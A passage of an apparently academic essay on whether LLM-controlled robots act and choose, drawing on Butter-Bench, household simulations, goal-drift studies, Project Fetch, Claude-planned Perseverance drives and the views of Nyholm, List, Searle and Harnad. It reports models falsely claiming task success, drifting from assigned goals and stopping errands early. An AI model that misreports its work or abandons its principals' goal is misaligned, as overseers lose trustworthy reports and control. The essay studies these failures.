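A robot doesn't need a language model to guide its actions well once it has started them. Shakey's supervising program repeated steps that had failed and skipped steps that were no longer necessary. But people had to describe every relevant condition to Shakey in advance, whereas a language model might recognise a problem that nobody had described.

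### Passing the butter

The fullest test of this on a physical robot is *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tries out language models in real workplaces. The researchers had language models run errands in an office with a TurtleBot 4, which has the base of a robot vacuum cleaner, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The robot's own software builds a map, finds routes and avoids obstacles. The researchers chose such a simple robot so that the results would depend on the language model and not on a second network that controls an arm.

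The model ran in a command loop, with commands for driving a certain distance, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, waiting and docking. It could also exchange messages with people on Slack, an office chat program. There were six tasks:

- **Search:** drive from the dock to the exit and find the packages that have arrived there.
- **Infer:** work out which package probably contains butter. One bag has a snowflake and a note to keep it refrigerated.
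- **Absence:** bring butter to someone who is no longer at the place marked on the map, notice this, and ask where the person is or keep looking.
- **Wait:** deliver the butter and stay until the person has taken it.
- **Plan:** reach the kitchen in moves of no more than four metres each.
- **Whole errand:** collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes, with confirmation at both handovers.

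Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people steered the robot through a web page with the same commands. They didn't know the tasks or the layout of the office beforehand.

| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Whole errand | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
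| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

With only five attempts per task, one success changes a task's score by 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11, a difference too small to rank them. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be explained by the small number of attempts. The human score for waiting is less certain, because Sharrock and colleagues report 67 percent in their results but cite 50 percent for tasks that need confirmation in their discussion of the study's limitations.

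### What went wrong in the office

Some failures were mainly perceptual. GPT-5 was weakest at interpreting images, and models often mistook stairs for ramps or other surfaces. A robot that makes this mistake may still be guiding its movement quite well, but towards the wrong thing.

The models also struggled with spatial planning. When the robot could move only four metres at a time, they kept picking points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls in between. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60 percent on this task to luck, because after several failed attempts the robot had drifted around a corner and happened to be within four metres of the kitchen. The model had kept its goal but hadn't found a better way to reach it.

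In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 tried to get a better view of the packages. It turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, recognised that this was too far, and then turned it 90 degrees to the left twice, which left it facing 135 degrees to the left of where it had started. The model wrote that it was lost and would go back to base to get its bearings. It had noticed its error and tried to correct it, which is part of what Frankfurt asks for, but it overcorrected and made things worse. It then abandoned the task, although it had already picked out the right bag as the likely one. The run counted as a failure, though the researchers point out that seeking more information when uncertain is usually a good habit.

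The absence task reveals the most about guidance, and all six models failed it every time. The request was to bring butter to a person, and driving to the marked desk was only a means of doing so. A robot that treats the errand as finished when it reaches an empty desk is no longer pursuing that goal. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of social understanding, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a model failed to recognise that the desk was empty or recognised it and did nothing.

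In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then sent the robot to its dock six seconds later, presumably with the butter still on the tray. The person had asked it to deliver the butter and head back to charge, so the robot followed the words of the request without achieving their purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 passed once, after telling the person it would leave when the butter was gone, but its reasoning was to wait briefly and then go. Saying it would wait for the pickup was enough to pass, so even this run doesn't clearly show that the robot's departure depended on the pickup.

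A different failure of persistence occurred while the team was still developing the test. The battery was running low, the dock was malfunctioning, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the instruction to redock. At first it reported the failed attempts and sensibly recommended that someone check the dock. The published log shows no reply except the same instruction. The model then produced pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. It wrote that the system had "chosen chaos", but nothing in the log suggests that this changed what the robot did. The model had stopped proposing ways to dock, even though the repeated instruction kept the goal in the text. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

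All six models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may well detect an empty desk. Robots have become better at handling objects since then. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist named Holson set 15 household challenges that he expected to take years, and the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Its robot washed windows and spread peanut butter. These challenges mostly test the control of hands and arms, which the butter tasks deliberately left out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns that most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings, and that we should not assume a skill transfers to new settings unless someone has shown that it does.

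### When the robot reports success too early

To guide a task it has started, a robot has to determine when to stop. Shaji and colleagues built a simulated household robot that ended each task by reporting whether it had succeeded, so they could compare the report with the actual positions of the objects in the simulator.

The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 always succeeded, and Qwen3 Coder succeeded in 80 percent of 400 runs. The second task, swapping the mug and the cube, was harder because the arm can hold only one object, so the robot had to put one of them down somewhere else first. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 runs, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5 percent of 306, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2 percent of 320 and GPT-4.1 in 44.4 percent of 81. The objects and the robot started in the same places every time, so the results cover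 only one arrangement of the room.

The models often recovered from failed steps without help. When a shelf was full or the arm was already holding something, they usually changed the plan but kept the goal, sometimes only after several failed attempts. Some models took the request to put everything away literally and tried to move the television. When that failed, they still put the three smaller objects in the cupboard.

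Recognising success was harder. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run, including the roughly 75 in which it had not swapped the objects. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success too often. Sometimes a model refused to start the second task because it wrongly took the task to be finished. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, an agent that believes it has achieved its goal is right to drop it. If these reports express anything like beliefs, the fault lies in the beliefs and not in a lack of commitment.

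False reports can also affect later tasks. The robot saved its reports in a memory it could search when it received a similar request. With up to three saved runs, the robot generally needed fewer commands, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded slightly more often, but Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at swapping. Shaji and colleagues suspect it was learning from failures it had recorded as successes. They propose that a person or a separate model check each report before the robot saves it.

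### Losing the goal along the way

During a long errand, the original request makes up a shrinking share of the text the model receives. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from the original goal, and they have measured it mainly in simulated office work.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for an invented company. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails then favoured the other goal, though none told the model to change goals. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, relative to runs without this pressure. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything except their goal reduced drift considerably.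 All four drifted to some degree, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models hold on to their goals much better when they start from the beginning. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with a score for each moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

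When all the money is invested, drift equals the share in the wrong stocks. If 80 percent is in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. Over 30 simulated trading periods under pressure, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, while all the newer models stayed at or near zero.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and showed them the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test, where the models had to switch from a temporary goal back to the main one, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money towards it, but failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held. A robot with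 this fault might resume its search for the sponge while still carrying the mug it should have put down.

These scores show how a model's behaviour changed, but not why. In a second simulation, the models had to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance, while messages and deaths in the queue pushed them to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. A hospital employee who gave up the insurance rule because of this risk would have reconsidered her plan, which Bratman allows, but the score would count this as drift.

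The takeover results are harder to excuse in this way. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same kind of pressure when they started afresh, and the main difference now was that they were given a record of someone else's bad decisions. The instructions stated the goal explicitly, even if the models perhaps took the record as evidence of what the company really wanted. If so little can dislodge a goal, the goal lacks the stability that Bratman describes. None of these experiments involved a robot, but a robot could face the same problem if one model replaced another halfway through an errand, or if the robot retrieved a misleading record from its memory.

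### Leaving the movement to something else

The sponge robot's language model could be guiding the drive even though a faster controller turns the wheels. The coasting driver still guides his car, although gravity does all the work of moving it.

People also leave most fine movement to trained routines. A practised typist writing a letter thinks about the sentence, not her fingers, yet she is writing the letter intentionally. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review of Frankfurt's view, argues that Anscombe's account can handle such automatic and habitual actions too. The typist can say why she is writing the letter, even if she can't say how her fingers found the keys.

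But the typist's pupils also adjust while she types, and she doesn't guide them. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler draws on psychological research to explain how the processes an individual guides differ from those that merely occur. Frankfurt considered this the deepest challenge in the theory of action. For the robot, a practical difference may be enough to begin with. The typist can feel or see that something has gone wrong and stop mid-word, but she can't stop her pupils from widening. The movements a controller produces are like her typing only if the language model receives information about them and can interrupt or redirect them.

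Many robots differ from people in how they guide an action they have started. SayCan's language model, for example, receives no report when the gripper drops the sponge, whereas a person who drops a cup usually feels it slip.

Reports can also come too late. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most reliable model in the simulated household, took 30 to 150 seconds to respond to each request. That may be fast enough to choose another room, but not to save a mug that is sliding off a tray. Reports can be wrong, too. The simulation software could check whether an object was attached to the arm, but a faulty sensor on a real robot might report a successful grasp when the gripper had closed on nothing.

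The office robot took a picture every second while it moved, but in the published logs these pictures appear in the report that follows the movement, so the model apparently could not use them to stop halfway. During testing, one model tried to warn people about some stairs. It moved the robot closer to take a photo, misjudged the distance and drove it over the edge.

People can't correct everything they do once they've started either. Someone who throws a dart can't control it after it leaves her hand, but she still threw it. A command to drive 20 centimetres is perhaps like throwing a dart, but a command to cross the building is less like it, because much can go wrong on the way and the model would get no information about it until the end.

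## Whether the model, the robot or the people act

When the sponge robot fetches a sponge, a person has asked for it, a language model has picked a room, and a route-finding program has steered the wheels. Any one of them might have acted, or they might have acted together. We can see what depends on the answer by comparing a robot dog that people programmed with a model's help, a Mars rover that followed a model's route, and laboratories where a model picks the next experiment. People decide less in each case than in the one before.

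### A robot dog and a beach ball

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of whom had much experience with robots, into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. Each team tried to get its robot to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass, first using the manufacturer's controller, then steering with a program of its own, and finally without anyone steering. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball and push it around, but not bring it back.

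An accident that day raises the question of who acted. The team with Claude was controlling its robot through a program that Claude had mostly written. The team told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot charged towards the table until the organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

On a view that goes back to Anscombe and Davidson, the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light may also alert a burglar without meaning to. Likewise, the team intentionally sent the robot forward and, in doing so, unintentionally sent it at their colleagues' table. Claude is a weaker candidate for having done this, because it supplied the means but people picked the speed and the time. The robot is an even weaker one, since nothing in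 Anthropic's account suggests that it would have stopped for the table.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, later did most of the programming without a team. A researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved each command and each move to the next task. The model took less than ten minutes for four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without Claude 361.

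The researcher could have vetoed any command, but a veto gives little control without time to think. The model took about 12 minutes on average for five tasks, and Ilie and colleagues count 1,045 lines of code. If that code is from a single trial, the rate is about 86 lines a minute, too fast for careful review. Someone approving commands at that speed might catch an obviously dangerous one, but she would hardly be choosing how the robot connects to its camera.

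Claude still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. People who steered by hand noticed when the ball rolled off course, worked out what was wrong with their last command, and adjusted the next one. Frankfurt calls this kind of correction guidance, and the people were better at it than Claude, although Claude had outpaced them at programming.

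### Who drove the Mars rover

NASA's rover Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Claude had planned, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover. Claude received images from orbit, data on the slope of the ground, and what JPL's engineers had learned from years of driving. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions, according to Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet*.

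The engineers then tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover and made some small changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. They also planned the opening stretch of the second drive themselves, as NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* explains. JPL's announcement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" slightly overstates Claude's part.

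The rover's own software, AutoNav, picked the exact route. It makes 3D maps of the ground ahead, identifies hazards and plans a way around them without further direction from Earth, according to The Robot Report. On the second drive, it could pick routes only inside the "keep-in zones" marked on NASA's map. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* uses black lines in front of the rover to show the paths it was comparing from moment to moment. The mission's drivers use this animation to understand why the rover took one path over another.

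Before Claude was involved, human planners mapped Perseverance's general route across a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, and AutoNav handled the finer points, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. So in December, Claude took over work from the people on Earth, not from the rover.

A signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so neither Claude nor the engineers could have steered it around a rock during a drive. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, and the rover averaged about 1.6 metres a minute. It would have gone some 66 metres between sending a picture and receiving an answer. Claude had also finished its work before the drive began, so it could not guide the drive in Frankfurt's sense. AutoNav could guide it, but it can't plan far ahead.

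The question of who drove the 246 metres is easier to answer for one feature of the drive at a time. Claude's waypoints mostly explain why the rover took one way through the rocks rather than another. The drivers explain why it had more detailed instructions in the sandy corridor, and AutoNav explains why it passed a rock on one side rather than the other. List's test for control gives the same results, because different waypoints would have changed the general route but not how AutoNav compares paths around a rock.

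AutoNav considers several paths before the rover takes one, so it fits McCarthy's idea of a chooser rather well, even though it is not a language model. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) says that Mars rovers in general don't decide whether or how they explore. The paper is right that a rover can't decline to explore, but the claim about "how" seems too strong for a machine that compares paths on board.

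They could answer that people wrote the software and drew the zones. But they also accept that an animal acts within limits, sometimes very tight ones. For example, they say a cat can decide whether to push a glass off a table but not whether to shed hair. The keep-in zones similarly limit the rover but leave it more than one path. Their better argument is that an agent's own history must shape what it does. None of the accounts of the December drives suggests that AutoNav learned anything on the first drive that changed how it drove on the second.

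### Laboratories that pick their next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system designs experiments, and robots carry them out. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe it, the system proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it and uses the result to form the next hypothesis. It can repeat this cycle for a long time without human feedback.

Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2023, was an early system with a language model in charge. GPT-4 searched the web and technical manuals, planned chemical reactions and wrote code for a machine that measures out liquids. People still carried the sample plates between machines. In a separate test, the model picked reaction conditions round by round, but the results it received came from a collection of reactions that chemists had already run.

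In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and given the model the goal of making proteins more cheaply outside living cells. The model designed mixtures, the laboratory prepared and measured them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. A program checked that each design was complete before the laboratory ran it. By the companies' own figures, costs fell by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method, but a lower cost doesn't show how the model arrived at its designs.

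Picking the next experiment from the last result doesn't require a language model either, since ordinary statistical programs do it. To test whether the model was trying to make the protein cheaper, an experimenter could tell it halfway through that one ingredient had become ten times as expensive. A model that chooses mixtures for their cost should then use less of that ingredient, while one that merely continues in the direction of the last successful batch would not respond to the price change.

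### Partners under supervision

The table shows how people, models and other machines divided the work.

| | Who set the goal | Who generated the options | Who could veto | What corrected the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog, 2025 | The organisers, then the team for each step | The team and Claude | The team, and the organiser at the power switch | A person steering, or the team's program during autonomous attempts |
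| Robot dog, 2026 | The researchers | Claude | The researcher, command by command | Claude's program, too poorly to fetch the ball |
| Perseverance | The mission team | Claude for most of the route, AutoNav for the paths between waypoints | The engineers, before the drive | AutoNav |
| GPT-5 laboratory, 2026 | The two companies | GPT-5 | The checking program and the staff | The laboratory's machines, with GPT-5 changing only the next batch |

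In every row, people set the goal. For Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, this matters a great deal. He thinks machines such as automated cars do act, but not on their own. He separates four kinds of agency by what a system can do, each within some limited area such as traffic:

- **Basic agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of representations of its surroundings.
- **Principled agency:** it also keeps to rules while pursuing them, as a football player does.
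- **Supervised and deferential agency:** someone also watches over it and can stop it or take control.
- **Responsible agency:** it can understand criticism of what it does, and defend or change its conduct in response.

Nyholm denies that an automated car has responsible agency, because it can't discuss its reasons for acting. A language model can discuss the reasons for what it does at length, but the experiments on written reasoning showed that the reasons a model gives for a decision can be quite different from what caused it. Being able to discuss reasons is therefore not enough to show that a model has responsible agency.

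Nyholm's main comparison is between an automated car and a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting individually, he says, because playing was her own idea. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, parent and child are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. He thinks an automated car is like the child raking leaves, because someone else picks the destination and can take over.

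*Instrumental Robots* summarises this as an argument from supervised agency to collaborative agency. But the child with the toys is supervised too, and Nyholm says she acts individually. The raking is collaborative because the parent started it and set its goal, so a robot that started a task itself could act individually even under constant supervision.

In reply to Nyholm, List accepts that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. He claims only that a system has a form of free will during the phases when it is making choices. Between prompts, it may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is suspended. He adds that some of these phases could be long. For example, a drone might watch a coastline for months and respond to threats that nobody had described in advance.

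The comparison with hibernation is imperfect, because an animal wakes up with its own needs, while the sponge robot starts up with someone else's request. But List's reply doesn't depend on whether an assigned goal can ever be the robot's own. A waiter who brings the soup a customer ordered is acting, even though the customer began that phase of activity and chose the soup.

### How the two views fare

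When the robot dog charged at the table, it was carrying out a command to walk for five seconds. It didn't represent the table or any goal that the walk might serve, so on either view it wasn't acting. A dog running a program that detects the ball and heads for it does have basic agency, because it pursues a goal on the basis of a representation. Nyholm's own example of basic agency, taken from Pettit, is an imaginary robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A program written entirely by people would also meet this standard, so meeting it doesn't show anything specific to Claude.

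The 2026 version fits Nyholm's picture better, because the researcher supervises and Claude does most of the work. It also fits List's if needing approval doesn't end a phase of choosing, and there is little reason to think it does. An employee whose manager signs every order still chooses what to order, provided the manager doesn't rewrite the list. The office robots in Butter-Bench had no such step-by-step review.

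Perseverance is a harder case for Nyholm. For him, supervision requires an authority that can stop the machine or take over, and nobody could do this in time on Mars. He also counts engineers who monitor a machine and update it later, so the rover's drivers qualify. But if changing a machine's software next week counts as supervision, almost every machine is supervised, and we learn little about any one drive by saying so.

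"Partner" also seems a generous word for the rover. Someone who rakes leaves for a parent knows what the parent wants and can tell when they have misunderstood each other. AutoNav receives waypoints and zones but, as far as its published descriptions show, has no representation of the people who set them. Nyholm defines collaborative agency as doing things together with somebody else, which leaves open whether a partner needs to know that it has one. If a partner does need to know, Claude is perhaps a better candidate than AutoNav, because the text it received described what the engineers wanted.

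The laboratory case fits both views best. People supplied the goal and could stop the work, which is enough for Nyholm's view, and the model picked one experiment after another over several rounds, which provides the long phase that List's view calls for. The two views are compatible because they answer different questions. Nyholm asks whether the machine acts independently of people, and List asks whether it chooses anything while running. Similarly, a doctoral student who works on her supervisor's topic may choose every experiment without working independently.

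Nyholm mainly wants to know who is responsible, and his view has an advantage on that question. In one of his cases, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child holds the gun. The child acts, but we hold the adult responsible. The sponge robot's broken vase is similar.

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that many people may be involved without having any obvious shared project. This is no great difficulty for the rover, whose planners and engineers work on one mission. It is more serious for the sponge robot. The person who wants a sponge, the company that built the robot and the company that trained the model may never have heard of each other. Calling them all partners in fetching the sponge doesn't tell us which of them to ask about the vase.

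### The network, the conversation or the whole robot

Suppose we decide that something artificial chose the kitchen. It could be the network, one running conversation, or the whole robot.

It seems wrong to say that the network itself makes the choice, even though it computes the probabilities for each command. The same network can run many robots at once. If one sponge robot goes to the kitchen while another goes to the bathroom, the network would have chosen both rooms at the same moment. It would also be strange to say that the network wants a sponge, since that goal appears only in the text of particular conversations. Anthropic counts instances of Claude as separate agents, describing its team of four people, each using a separate instance, as an "eight-agent" team.

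A conversation does contain a goal, a record of what has happened and sometimes a plan. But it is an odd sort of thing to be an agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are hard to identify at all. A language model is stateless, which means that it stores nothing from one call to the next, so other software has to give it the earlier text again each time. Perrier and Bennett think that anything we call an agent must meet four conditions:

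- **Identifiability:** we can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent while it is running.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent from one session to the next.
- **Consistency:** its descriptions and actions do not contradict each other.

They start with the simplest case, one prompt and one reply with no memory or tools. Nothing in that exchange separates an agent from the network, the person's prompt or the surroundings the text describes. Asking again doesn't help, because the reply may differ and there is no way to tell whether the same agent gave both replies.

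The problem is less severe for the sponge robot in a command loop. The network has no memory of its own, but the stored text supplies one. Together they can carry out a long task, much as a person with a poor memory can run a long errand by relying on a notebook.

Still, a robot's text is much easier to replace than a person's past. Someone could copy the conversation to a second robot, and both would then continue from the same record. Someone could also keep the conversation but change the network. In the simulated investment experiments, some models did worse when they continued another model's conversation than when they started afresh. We could describe such a change as one agent getting a new network, if we count agents by conversations, or as a new agent taking over another's task, if we count them by networks.

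List says free will belongs to the whole AI system and not to the computer as a physical device, just as a human being has free will and a brain does not. He thinks this view is especially natural for a robot or a self-driving car. The whole system also has the advantage of including everything that choosing and acting require. The conversation contains the goal, the network selects a command, and the wheels take the sponge to the person who asked for it.

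A robot's body also helps with part of the problem that Perrier and Bennett raise. They say that physical embodiment and a unified mind anchor the identity of human agents, and a robot at least has the body. We can point to the sponge robot, follow it down the hallway and find it in the same flat tomorrow. Its body also preserves some of its state, since the sponge stays on the tray while the network has no record of it. But the body alone doesn't make it the same agent in every sense that matters. If the company installs a different network overnight and deletes the records, the same body may behave quite differently.

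List's answer also leaves open where the system ends. The sponge robot's network may run on a server in another country, but in principle that distance no more divides the system than long nerves would divide a brain from a hand. Perseverance is a harder case, because Claude ran on Earth, 362 million kilometres from the rover, and engineers checked and changed its plan before the rover drove. If the system includes everything that shaped the drive, the engineers are part of it.

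This may be the right result for the rover. List also holds that well-organised groups such as corporations can be agents with free will, because they too pursue goals, have alternatives and control what they do. On that view, the mission could be the agent that crossed the rocks, with Claude and AutoNav doing part of its work. AutoNav could still choose a path inside its zone, just as an employee can decide where to put the shelves in a shop the company decided to open.

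We can draw a narrower boundary around the sponge robot by asking which parts must work together for it to make a correction. When the robot finds the bathroom door closed, its sensors, text, network and wheels all take part in the response, but the person who asked for the sponge does not. The best candidate for an agent is therefore the robot together with its network and current text, for as long as the errand lasts. Whether the same agent does the next errand depends on how much of the record the robot keeps.

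### When people say that the robot chose

JPL writes that the rover "chose" a path, and the word probably seemed odd to few readers. People may use it more cautiously when they think about what it implies. According to *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Shepherd found in 2015 that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume that the robots are conscious. Nahmias and colleagues found in 2019 that emotions such as guilt, pride and regret help to explain when people do so. List cites a 2024 study by Astobiza of public beliefs about AI systems, which also suggests that people generally don't think these systems have free will.

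These findings are awkward for List, who leaves consciousness out of his definition but wants his checklist to capture key features of the ordinary notion of free will. If most people would stop saying that a robot has free will once they learned that it feels nothing, he has left out something they care about. He could reply that "free will" makes people think of blame and that they would be less strict about "choice". Studies of free will can't test this reply. An experimenter would have to show people the sponge robot driving to the kitchen, vary what they are told about its program and its feelings, and ask whether the robot, its programmer or the person who wanted the sponge chose the room.

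A machine's appearance may also affect the answer. *Who Is to Blame?* describes a finding by Serenko that users assign more responsibility to a virtual agent (a character on a screen) when it appears more autonomous. The finding is about responsibility, not choice, but if a robot has a face, people might credit it with decisions that they would attribute to the programmer if the same software ran in a plain box.

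The same paper mentions Jones and Nisbett's suggestion that people explain others' actions by inner factors and their own by external ones. If this extends to machines, someone who gives a robot a bad command may be quick to say that the robot decided to carry it out. After the robot dog charged at the table, Anthropic instead blamed its staff's arithmetic. Anthropic had some interest in that explanation because it developed the model that had written most of the program, but the calculation supports it, since a robot that walks at one metre per second for five seconds travels five metres.

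## Whether choice needs meaning, commitment or life

Suppose the sponge robot passes every test so far. It predicts what it would find in the kitchen and the bathroom, uses those predictions to pick a room, follows its plan, and tries another way when a door is closed. Some philosophers would still deny that it chose anything. They might say that the word "kitchen" means nothing to the robot, that the robot cannot take what it does as its own, or that nothing matters to it because it isn't alive. Making the robot faster or more reliable would not answer any of these objections.

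### A room inside a robot

The best-known objection about meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980). In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, identifying both by their shapes. The people outside regard the incoming symbols as questions about a story and the ones he hands out as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

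Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply is that the computer needs a body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the proposal that a computer would have genuine understanding if it operated a robot that perceived and moved about. Searle responds by imagining himself in the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. *The Robot Reply* (Lee, 2002) quotes his conclusion that the robot has "no intentional states at all", meaning that none of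 its states is about anything.

Applied to the sponge robot, the argument goes like this:

1. A person could run the robot's program by hand without understanding any of its symbols, including those that come from the camera and those that go to the wheels.
2. If running the program were enough for understanding, this person would understand the symbols.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding, even inside a robot.
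4. The robot has nothing else that could give it understanding.
5. So the robot has no beliefs about the kitchen and cannot choose to go there because of one.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. Searle's answer about memorising the rules depended on the whole system being in the man's head. He can memorise the robot's program, but the camera and wheels stay outside him, and so does any connection they create between the word "kitchen" and the kitchen. Searle thinks this connection is irrelevant because it only gives the man more symbols. But the man is doing the job of the robot's processor, and someone can hold that the whole robot understands without holding that its processor does.

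Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also doubt that we can trust our intuitions about the man when the program is as large as a modern network. They estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do the calculations GPT-3 does to summarize a 1,750-token essay in 250 tokens. Searle could reply that the man would understand no more Chinese after 500 million years than after one year, and that seems right. But a man with a rule book is so unlike the process we want to judge that our confidence about him may not carry over to it.

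Searle accepts that machines can think. He considers the brain a machine, and he holds that any machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could have a mind. He objects to the idea that the right program is enough to produce one. To apply his view to a robot, we would have to know which of the brain's causal powers are needed for a mind, and whether sensors and motors could supply any of them.

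Until then, he would treat "the robot chose the kitchen" like "the door knows when to open". He thinks we say such things because our tools are extensions of our purposes. On this reading, talk of a robot's choice is convenient shorthand.

### Connecting words to things

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned Searle's objection into a problem that engineers could try to solve. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that he asked in 1990 how symbols could have meaning for a system itself, rather than a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. If symbols can't get their meaning from other symbols alone, and a network trained on text has nothing but symbols, then its words mean nothing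 to it.

He also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. For the word "sponge", it would work roughly like this:

1. A sponge casts a pattern on the system's sensors, and the system forms a copy of this pattern, called an iconic representation. It can use such copies to tell whether two things look alike.
2. The system reduces these copies to the features that identify sponges from any angle and distinguish them from, say, bars of soap. The result is a categorical representation.
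3. The word "sponge" becomes the name of this category.
4. Once the system has enough basic words of this kind, it can combine them into descriptions of things it has never seen, such as a sponge on a piano.

Harnad expected neural networks to handle the sensory part and a symbolic program to do the combining, according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A vision-language-action model is fairly close to this design, though a single network does both jobs.

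A camera doesn't always help, however. The simulated robot of Shaji and colleagues received its list of nearby objects as text, and so does the sponge robot that reads "on the counter: a kettle and two mugs". It is rather like Searle inside his robot, since the camera's output reaches it as more symbols. For Harnad's solution to work, the network needs the image or something derived from it, not just a caption.

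Keshet doubts that even images are enough. He cites research in which models that take in pictures or sound rely too heavily on text and describe things that are not there. Robots can instead rely too heavily on images. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, a robot given no instructions did almost as well on kitchen tasks as one that received them, because the task could be inferred from the scene. How much a robot relies on words or images therefore varies with its training, and experimenters can measure it.

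*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that Harnad's solution fails anyway. One difficulty is that it connects a word to another state inside the system. If "sponge" names a pattern derived from images, we can still ask what makes that pattern about sponges rather than yellow rectangles. Direct contact with the world isn't enough either, since a thermometer is in contact with the air and few people believe it has thoughts about the weather.

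### Meaning on loan

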